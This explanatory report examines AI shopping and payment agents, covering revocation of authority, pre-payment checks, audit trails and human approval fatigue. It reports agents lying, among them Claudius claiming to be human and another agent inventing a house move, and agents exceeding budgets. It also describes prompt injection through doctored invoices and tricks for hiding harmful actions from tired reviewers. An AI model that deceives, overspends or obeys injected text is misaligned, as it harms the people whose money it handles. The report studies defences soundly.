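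Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of software in which several AI agents worked together, and their method correctly identified which agents should keep their authority in every run. It also preserved 320 shared agents that a simpler method would have cut off. The method does not deliver the messages withdrawing authority, so a delayed message could still leave the delivery agent working. Nor does it determine how much of the $500 each agent should keep.

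Even a prompt message may arrive after the coffee agent has placed an order. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires the system to handle actions begun under the old permission by letting them finish, blocking them or finding another valid permission for them. If the payment is already final, the owner can only ask the roaster for a refund.

### Checks just before the payment

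Some designs give the final decision to separate software that checks each payment. In the Authority Protocol that Blackburn and colleagues propose, an AI agent can suggest a payment but has no unrestricted access to payment credentials. The record of its authority includes its spending limits and whether it may delegate to others. When the coffee agent proposes a $180 order, the system takes these steps:

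1. It computes a hash from the exact payment, including the amount and recipient.
2. It checks the coffee agent's authority and the firm's rules, using information recent enough for the level of risk.
3. It reserves $180, so that no other agent can spend the same money.
4. It asks an authorised person to approve the payment if it falls outside the agent's limits, for example because the recipient is new.
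5. It issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.
6. The software connected to the bank or card network computes the hash again from the payment instruction and compares the two.

If the system receives no response after sending the payment, it must check whether the payment went through before trying again. This protects against the kind of lost confirmation that cost the café an extra $200. The reservation would also keep the four agents within the $500 limit if they all paid through the same system. The paper specifies this design but does not report an experiment testing it.

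Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, tested a similar design, which uses a separate control system, on 48 scripted cases from four areas of finance. In 36 of them, an attacker tried to obtain an improper payment, for example by changing the recipient or reusing an old approval. All 36 attacks succeeded when the agent had direct access to payments. Common checks in the software around the agent let 20 through, and the separate control system blocked all 36. All three setups accepted the eight legitimate payments. In the other four cases, the payment was valid but the service never arrived, and the separate system did not mark the transaction as complete.

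The test used no language model and did not include several agents sharing a limit. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect scores are expected when a check is mandatory. The results show that the checks worked as designed, but they don't measure how often real agents would make improper payments.

| Design | What it checks before money moves | Would it hold the café's four AI agents to $500? |
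|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Who the person and agent are, and what the person permitted | Only if another system kept the total |
| Prakash | Signatures, permitted actions, expiry and number of handovers | Only if another system kept the total |
| Zhu and Wang | Whether the agent owns enough unspent budget | Yes, if every payment used the gateway |
| Blackburn and colleagues | Current authority, the exact payment and available money | Yes, if every payment used the system |
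| Gong and colleagues | The agent, its mandate, current rules, approvals and the exact payment | Not tested |

### How the audit trail decays

Suppose the coffee agent engages a sourcing agent to find a roaster. The sourcing agent engages a negotiating agent to agree a price, and the negotiating agent engages a payment agent. This longer chain has six links, running from the owner to the café's agent, then to the coffee, sourcing, negotiating and payment agents, and finally to the roaster.

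Assume that each link leaves a usable record with a probability of 0.95, and that losing one record makes it no more or less likely that another is lost. The probability that an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If each link kept a usable record 95% of the time, a rate chosen for illustration and not measured, about one six-link chain in four would have at least one gap. With twelve links, the probability of a complete record would fall to 54%. To reconstruct 95% of six-link chains, each link would need to keep a usable record about 99.1% of the time.

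Record losses are often not independent. If one cloud company stores all six records and always keeps or loses them together, the investigator can reconstruct 95% of chains. If the losses never fall in the same chain, the six 5% risks add up to 30%, and the investigator can reconstruct 70%. Any other pattern of losses gives a result between 70% and 95%, as long as 0.95 is right for each link.

That rate may be too high for disputed transactions, because a company that overcharged the café has a reason to keep poor records or delete them. If the probability fell to 0.8 per link for these transactions, an investigator could reconstruct only about 26% of the chains, again assuming independence.

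Records can be deleted before anyone needs them. The company running the sourcing agent might delete its logs after 30 days, but the owner might not notice the overcharge until the quarterly accounts. Keeping the logs longer or storing a second copy would help.

In other cases the record exists but the owner cannot get it. The negotiating agent's company may compete with the coffee agent's company and refuse to reveal the prices it obtained. If the negotiating agent's company is based abroad, the owner might need help from a foreign court, which would cost far more than a $200 coffee order. A regulator may have stronger powers to demand the record, but is unlikely to use them for one café.

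A complete set of records may still not explain a decision. Suppose all six logs survive and show that the sourcing agent considered two roasters selling the same beans and chose the more expensive one. The logs might include a reason the model wrote at the time, but it may not accurately describe what caused the choice. Gong and colleagues keep such explanations separate from the control system's record, which gives a fixed code for each refusal or referral to a person. The code can explain why the system stopped a payment, but not why the agent preferred the more expensive roaster.

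If the agents paid through x402, the public blockchain would not show the reasons for the choice either, since it records only the payment. Gong argues elsewhere that someone has to check whether every economically important step in a long chain stayed within the principal's mandate. For the almond milk, complete records would at least show that the café's agent left out the nut warning when it wrote its request to the milk agent.

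### When a signed chain is easier to audit than people

Chains of human subcontractors leave gaps too. If the owner's purchasing manager used a broker who phoned a wholesaler, an investigator might find an invoice, a few emails and two conflicting accounts of the call. A signed chain can be much better evidence. Prakash's completed token shows who authorised the task, which agents passed it on, what limits applied at each handover, what result the last agent reported and whether anyone checked it. In tests, software verified a chain with five handovers in under a millisecond.

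Because each new token in a chain of this kind contains all the earlier blocks, the investigator needs only one copy of the final token rather than six separate records. If the payment agent and the roaster each independently have a 95% chance of keeping a copy, at least one copy will survive 99.75% of the time, compared with the 74% figure for when each company keeps only its own record.

A human broker still has one advantage, which is that an investigator can question them about their reasons. For establishing who authorised what, though, the signed chain should be easier to audit under these conditions:

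- Each agent signs its own handover. Otherwise, as *OAuth Actor Receipts* explains, a merchant has to trust that the company that issued the latest token copied the earlier steps faithfully.
- An investigator can see the whole chain, even if some merchants see only part of it.
- Each signing key can be traced to a legal person, which may require some kind of registry.
- Every payment goes through a system that checks the chain. If the coffee agent also has the café's card number, it can buy beans without leaving a signed record.
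- Someone else confirms the result. In Prakash's system, the last agent's report that it finished the job is its own claim unless the agent that delegated the task or an outside party also signs it.
- Someone keeps a copy of the final token for long enough and has to produce it in a dispute.

A signature also identifies a key, not the AI model behind it, so the coffee agent's company could switch to a cheaper model and keep signing with the same key. To detect this, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines the key with a fingerprint of the model, measurements of its behaviour and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. The paper proves that the method can detect such changes, but only under stated assumptions.

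The companies in the chain also need compatible systems, and many may not be ready. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that connect AI agents to tools through MCP, a common protocol. None of the servers checked who was connecting. MCP has since added an optional way to check, but it covers only the connection between an agent and a server, so the roaster could verify the payment agent without learning anything about the four agents before it.

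## Can people still supervise AI agents that spend money?

A signed record of a purchase is mainly useful once something has gone wrong. To prevent a bad purchase, a person has to see it and recognise the problem while they can still stop the payment. Their chances depend on when the AI agent has to ask them, how quickly the payment becomes final, and whether they are still attentive.

### Four kinds of approval

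When users must approve each purchase, as in ChatGPT Wallet, they can take as long as they like to decide, unless the offer expires, and no money moves if they refuse. But *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

A user who sees $90 of oat milk on a screen can't tell from it that another agent ordered the same milk an hour earlier. The seller's terms matter too. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that requiring users to review them before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

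In the second kind, the person approves an instruction in advance. They see the limits, such as the price and the merchant, but not necessarily the final order. They can withdraw the instruction until the agent acts on it, which may be soon. In AP2's gold sneakers example, the agent signed for the payment 13 seconds after the person approved the instruction. If several agents are involved, the withdrawal also has to reach the right one in time.

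With a threshold, the agent asks for approval only when a purchase is above a certain amount or meets another condition, such as involving a new supplier. Companies often set these rules in approval matrices, which list who must approve what. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* includes these matrices in a model for corporate purchasing by AI agents.

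People can inspect an agent's purchases afterwards by reading receipts, statements and logs. This comes too late to prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the agent from repeating it. OpenAI's October 2026 disclosures about its agents' misconduct are a reason not to rely on an AI agent's own account of what it did, so a reviewer should also check the merchant's and bank's records.

| Kind of approval | What the person sees | Time available | What they can stop or reverse |
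|---|---|---|---|
| Each purchase | The order and total, but not always the terms or the rejected options | Until the offer expires | The whole purchase |
| Instruction in advance | The limits | Unlimited before approval, perhaps seconds afterwards | Anything the agent has not yet bought |
| Above a threshold | Only the purchases that meet the condition | Until the offer expires, for those purchases | Those purchases; the rest only afterwards |
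| Inspection afterwards | Receipts, statements and logs | Until the deadline for returns or disputes | Future purchases, and past ones if a refund or chargeback is possible |

### Why some payments leave less time

After paying by card, a buyer can often cancel the order before it ships, return the goods or ask for a chargeback. BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company, says chargebacks leave merchants at risk for 120 days, although the deadline can vary with the card network and the type of dispute.

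Instant bank payments remove most of that time. FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, delivers money within seconds at any hour, "with instant finality of payment," according to the Cleveland Fed's *An Update on the Federal Reserve’s Instant Payments Service* (2023). Banks can delay a payment if they suspect fraud, as PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* explains, but an order for the wrong item is unlikely to look like fraud.

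Digital-currency payments can be just as fast. An x402 payment on the Avalanche blockchain takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds in total, according to Avalanche's documentation, and nobody can reverse it afterward.

A person can't read and judge an order in two seconds, so people have to supervise these payments before the agent sends them. For example, a firm could have its software hold payments to new suppliers for an hour, although it would lose some of the speed that made the method attractive.

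### What it takes to review 200 purchases a day

Suppose the café has grown into a chain, and its AI agent proposes 200 purchases a day. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes. If 1% of the purchases are bad and the manager catches 70% of those, the number that still pass each day is:

200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6

That is about three bad purchases in a five-day week, compared with ten if nobody checked.

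Now suppose a threshold sends only 20 purchases to the manager, which cuts the review to 10 minutes. If the manager sees a share *q* of the bad purchases, the number of bad purchases that go through is 2 × (1 − 0.7*q*).

| What the manager reviews | Time per day | Bad purchases that pass per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 2.0 |
| 20 purchases, with 10% of the bad ones | 10 minutes | 1.86 |
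| 20 purchases, with half of the bad ones | 10 minutes | 1.3 |
| 20 purchases, with all of the bad ones | 10 minutes | 0.6 |
| All 200 purchases | 100 minutes | 0.6 |

A threshold that is no better than chance at finding bad purchases therefore achieves very little by this count, but it can still save a lot of money if it flags the expensive purchases. Suppose the 20 flagged purchases cost $400 each and the other 180 cost $20 each, all are equally likely to be bad, and a bad purchase is a total loss. The average daily loss would be $116 without review, $60 with the threshold and about $35 with full review. Full review would take 90 minutes more than the threshold and save only another $25 a day, which is probably less than the manager's time costs.

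Price is a poor guide to some kinds of harm, though. A carton of almond milk costs a few dollars and could make a customer with a nut allergy seriously ill. An agent could also place the same $20 order 50 times without any single order reaching a $400 threshold. The café would need other conditions, such as a list of forbidden ingredients and a daily spending limit.

The assumptions about speed and accuracy seem roughly plausible for a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. They took about 142 seconds each, or eight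 seconds per action.

At that speed and accuracy, the manager would finish in 26 minutes and let through 0.8 bad purchases a day. The participants also refused about 6% of the actions the task required. If the manager did the same, the café would lose about 12 good orders a day, which the simple calculation leaves out.

The accuracy figure may be slightly too low, because it counts a phone call to confirm a flight as overreach. Many people might welcome such a call, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Without that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach. But more than a third of the actions in the experiment were overreach, and no real money was at stake. Finding two bad purchases among 200 would probably be harder.

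### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Most measurements from deployed systems come from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands or change files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because most of the requests may deserve approval. The café's manager, for example, would accept 99.3% of purchases even while catching 70% of the bad ones.

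Accounts from users are more direct evidence. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some reports involved both problems. The sample includes only failures, so it cannot show how often review works.

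Because reviewers tire, asking them to check fewer actions could stop more of the dangerous ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 22% when the reviewer checked 72% of actions. This pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

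Suppose the same pattern holds at the café. The manager catches 70% of bad purchases for the first 50 reviews, then the rate falls steadily to 14% by the 90th and stays there. Over all 200 reviews, the manager would catch only about a third of the bad purchases and miss 1.3 a day. If the manager reviewed only purchases above a threshold that picked out half of the bad ones, they would catch about as many in a tenth of the time.

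Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding a harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get a harmful one approved 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review. When it sent only 26%, an attack with 50 harmless actions failed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent makes people worse at supervising it. People who rely on automation get less practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when they need to step in. A provider could worsen this by training its agents on user approvals, because a tired user's quick approval would count as a success. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results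 for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it is not yet clear how large the effect is for shopping.

One proposal is to plant known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. For the café, this would test the manager's attention much better than the approval rate does. If the manager missed most of the planted errors, the café could schedule breaks or send the manager fewer purchases to review.

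Software can also do some of the checking. In Anthropic's auto mode, an AI model reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic considers auto mode an improvement for people who had turned off approvals altogether, but arguably a step back for those who checked every action carefully.

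### How much freedom people give AI agents over time

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to approve fewer actions individually. According to The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

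The rise may reflect growing trust, but Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and some of the increase may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves, according to Anthropic's text, republished by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or fatigue, so repeated approvals are a risky basis for automatically giving an agent more freedom.

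*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that supervision changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That may be true for coding, where people can often watch the work and undo a change. But once a shopping agent has made an instant payment, interrupting it would only prevent further purchases.

People also seem more cautious about money, at least at first. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants could set a rule for each type of action: allow it, ask first or never do it. For spending, 31 chose to have the agent ask first.

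### Is the person who tapped "approve" a moral crumple zone?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame for an automated system's failure falls on a human who had little real control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing emergency.

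Whether this describes a shopper depends largely on what they could have noticed before approving the purchase. The shopper who wanted blue trousers had a real chance to refuse if the screen clearly showed underwear.

The term fits better if hidden text sent the agent to a fraudulent shop. The screen might show the right headphones at $89, with nothing to suggest the seller was fake. Blaming the shopper for approving would protect the provider, which had more control over how the agent read web pages.

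A single purchase can also contain both kinds of mistake. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that no longer includes checked bags. A parent could spot the wrong dates on an approval screen but might not know that an earlier offer had included bags.

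The number of requests also matters. A manager approving the 150th purchase of the day has the power to refuse it, but may no longer be paying enough attention to do so. If the provider could see that review times were falling while approvals stayed constant, it would be hard to blame only the manager. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking this pattern, but warn that employers could misuse the data to monitor staff.

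The comparison with pilots is imperfect because a shopper chooses to use the agent, benefits from it and usually risks money rather than a career. Card protections may also return some of that money. But the approval record could count against the shopper in a dispute, even when the screen left out the relevant fact.

### Should people keep approving every purchase?

OpenAI expects to move from approval of each purchase to approval in advance, backed by biometric checks and clear records of authorisation, according to its statement in Steele. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, thinks the current requirement to approve each purchase "will not last, and it shouldn't." In Wagman's view, an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

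Some of Anthropic's researchers take a similar view of AI agents in general. Blockchain News reports that they oppose rules requiring human approval of every action, because such rules could add friction without making people safer. Anthropic sells AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in agents interrupting people less, but the evidence on fatigue gives the researchers' argument some support.

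Payment rules may slow the change. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that UK and EU authentication rules traditionally assume that a person enters a PIN, gives a fingerprint or responds to a notification. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. Wagman's prediction may well prove right, but that depends on what companies decide to sell and what regulators allow.

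Yan's results are a reason for caution about replacing individual approvals with general rules. Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, so the agent rarely exploited a permissive rule. Of the rule-setters whom the agent asked about the lounge pass, 61% approved it, compared with 32% of those who reviewed each action. The experiment does not establish why, and Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment. People in all the groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control did not reliably indicate better protection.

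Wagman would still require approval for some purchases, and suggests "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" as one condition. This would keep a person involved where a mistake is hardest to undo. It seems a better rule than requiring approval for every purchase or setting only a price limit. The café's agent could buy $20 of returnable paper cups by card without asking, but would need approval to send $300 in stablecoins to a roaster the café had never used.

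## How do AI agents go wrong when they buy, sell and pay?

People who stop checking each purchase have to rely on the AI agent to understand the request, choose sensibly, stay within budget, resist scams and report truthfully what it did. Experiments have found failures in all five. The most detailed experiments used 2025 models that developers have since replaced, so their error rates are out of date. Tests from the autumn of 2026 suggest that some of the weaknesses remain.

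### Misread requests

AI agents are good at following simple instructions. Researchers from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI built a mock online shop to study how agents choose (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*). They showed each agent a page of eight products and asked it to pick one. The products came from eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. When the request set a budget, colour or brand, the newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost always picked a product that matched.

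Most real requests leave more unsaid, and many of the agents in Visa's shopping test failed to ask about what was missing.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents could not ask the people they represented any questions once trading began. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how to negotiate. The agents then bargained with one another on Slack, and nobody approved the deals. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

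One employee received the same model of snowboard he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but it probably did not know he had one. The purchase was authorised but wrong, and asking whether he already owned the board would have prevented it.

*Preference Is Not Permission*, a paper from October 2026, deals with when an agent should ask. It instructs a shopping agent to complete the purchase and to contact the shopper only if truly necessary. In one version, a second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If it finds the evidence insufficient, the software lets the agent do no more than ask for confirmation. A check like this might have stopped the café's order for almond milk, but only if the owner's warning about nuts had reached the second model.

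### Position, labels and price

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether agents would notice when one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product about 9% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time when the discount was 1%. A 1% discount on $89 headphones is only 89 cents, and the agents made fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%.

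Position on the page had a much larger effect. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each category, with random changes to the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then used a standard model of choice, the conditional logit, to separate the effects. Each product *j* has a score *U*, which adds up the contributions of its position, price and other features. The probability that the agent picks it from the eight products is:

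P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

Adding an amount *b* to one product's score multiplies the odds of choosing it by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplied the odds by about 2.9. With the label, a product that had a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to about 24%.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
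|---|---|---|---|
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top helped it about as much as halving its price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so results from one version may not apply to the next.

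Sellers can take advantage of these habits without lying. The researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which AI model was buying. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

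The study did not give people the same task, so its results do not show that the agents chose worse than people would have. Human shoppers also favour the top of the page and products that the shop endorses, and the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers. The shop's control over the order of the page and the "Overall Pick" label is more troubling for a principal, because the shop can use both to steer an agent that is supposed to work for the buyer.

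### Taking the first offer

AI agents may also have to deal with sellers' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and the customer's agent had to search for businesses, question them, choose a proposal and pay.

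The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

benefit to the customer = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. A meal without the required outdoor seating therefore counted as a loss of the full price, though most customers would judge it less harshly.

With a keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

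Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had set GPT-5 to do very little reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they found.

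This may be partly because the agents tended to accept whichever proposal arrived first. They chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, and with most models they almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. This doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but a business in such a market could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its price.

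A marketplace could wait until several proposals had arrived and then show them together. That should remove the advantage of speed, though the agent might still favour a particular place on the list.

### Bargaining and budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its own budget, and the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Budgets ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail, so the right decision was sometimes to walk away.

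Some AI buyers agreed to prices above their budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so 11.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.3% and GPT-4.1 2.2%. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 0.4%, but it closed relatively few deals. No model went over budget when its budget was at least the retail price.

Overspending is probably the easiest of these failures to prevent. A payment token with a spending cap would block any payment above the cap, even if the agent had already agreed to the price. Contract law would determine whether the principal still owed the seller.

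A spending cap does not stop an agent from overpaying within it. In some negotiations, the buyer's agent revealed a budget above the retail price, the seller's agent raised its offer to match, and the buyer's agent accepted. Agents with larger budgets also settled sooner, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. It may therefore be better to give the agent only a target price and have separate payment software enforce the maximum, so that the agent doesn't know the maximum and cannot reveal it.

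Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker model usually got the worse deal. When weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, they paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from itself. When they sold to DeepSeek-R1, they earned 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million because the products included property, so these percentages reflect expensive items like houses more than cheaper ones like headphones.

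Project Deal found a similar gap with much cheaper goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, and people exchanged goods according to the deals made in one of these. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

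The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the deals almost identically, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices.

Most ways of getting money back start with a complaint, so losses that shoppers don't notice are a problem for accountability. A shopper who receives blue underwear instead of trousers knows that something went wrong, but one who pays $14 for something that a better agent would have bought for $12 probably never finds out.

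### Manipulation by sellers and customers

Bansal and colleagues had some businesses in the simulated market cheat by using false awards, invented customer reviews, frightening claims about competitors or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest prompt injection had some success against Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and prompt injections often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

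Customers can talk an AI agent into a bad deal without using hidden text. Willison's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's office. They named it Claudius, told it to make a profit and let it chat with customers on Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes, heavy metal novelties, at a substantial loss, and that the shop lost money overall. In its review of the project's first phase, Anthropic credited Claudius with finding suppliers of unusual products but said it would not hire Claudius.

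The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with better tools, and the business became profitable. The Decoder reports that customers could still manipulate the agent and that it made legal mistakes. Profit is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, because ordinary sales can cover the money it gives away.

A larger test from November 2026 suggests that scams remain a problem. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. The choice of model may therefore matter more to a shopper's safety than any instruction the shopper adds.

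### How a doctored invoice could redirect a payment

Suppose the café's AI agent pays supplier invoices. The packaging supplier normally charges about $300 a month. A criminal sends the café a copy of a genuine invoice, with added text that directs the payment to a different bank account. The added text might be invisible to the owner.

The AI model receives the owner's instructions and the contents of the invoice as text, and it can't always tell which words carry the owner's authority. If it treats the added text as an instruction, it will prepare a payment to the criminal. The café did order the packaging, the supplier's name and the amount will look right, and a $500 spending limit would not stop the payment.

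A better defence is to keep a list of suppliers' bank details where the agent cannot change it. Ordinary payment software checks the account on each payment against the list and holds the payment if the details differ. The owner then calls the supplier on a number the café already has, since the criminal may have changed the one on the invoice. These steps work even if the text has misled the model, as long as the agent has no other way to pay.

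The same check protects human bookkeepers, whom criminals also target with false bank details. In the scripted tests by Gong and colleagues, a separate control system also stopped payments with a changed recipient.

### Untrue statements

Some agents also made false statements. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. In Project Deal, one agent was arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog. It apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online.

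Nobody lost money over the imaginary move, and the day with the dog went ahead. The same behavior could do harm if a seller's agent invented details about a bike's condition, or if a buyer's agent falsely told the café that it had checked a product for nuts.

AI systems can also be unreliable about products. In September 2026, the startup Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86% of the questions produced a recurring factual conflict, for example over a price or specification. A single mistaken service could create a conflict, so 86% is not the share of answers that were wrong. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, which gives it a commercial interest in finding errors.

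### The copycat Russell & Bromley shops

The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next bought it. Criminals then set up websites that imitated the old shop and offered discounts of up to 80%. When the scam-checking service Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags, ChatGPT replied with products, prices and links, some of which led to the fake shops (Retail Gazette, *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*, 2026).

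By June 2026 the case had become public. The fake shops took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT had also linked to copies of the homeware retailer Dunelm's website. National Trading Standards, a public consumer-protection body, warned in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* that such sites were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. Some of the sites reportedly disappeared from ChatGPT's results after OpenAI learned of them (Talk Android, *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*).

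National Trading Standards attributes the problem to "poisoning", and cites research on criminals who plant malicious documents in the data that developers use to train AI models. But ChatGPT may instead have found the copies through web search, since its answer linked to web pages and people were still searching for the closed shop. The cause matters because a provider can block a bad link quickly, while a flaw from training data could be much harder to find and remove.

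The problem extends beyond one retailer. In November 2026, the company Podqi published a test that checked 6,795 chatbot answers to questions about 151 brands (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Risky sites, including imitations of real shops and sites that sold knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. Smaller brands were more likely to lose out to scam sites.

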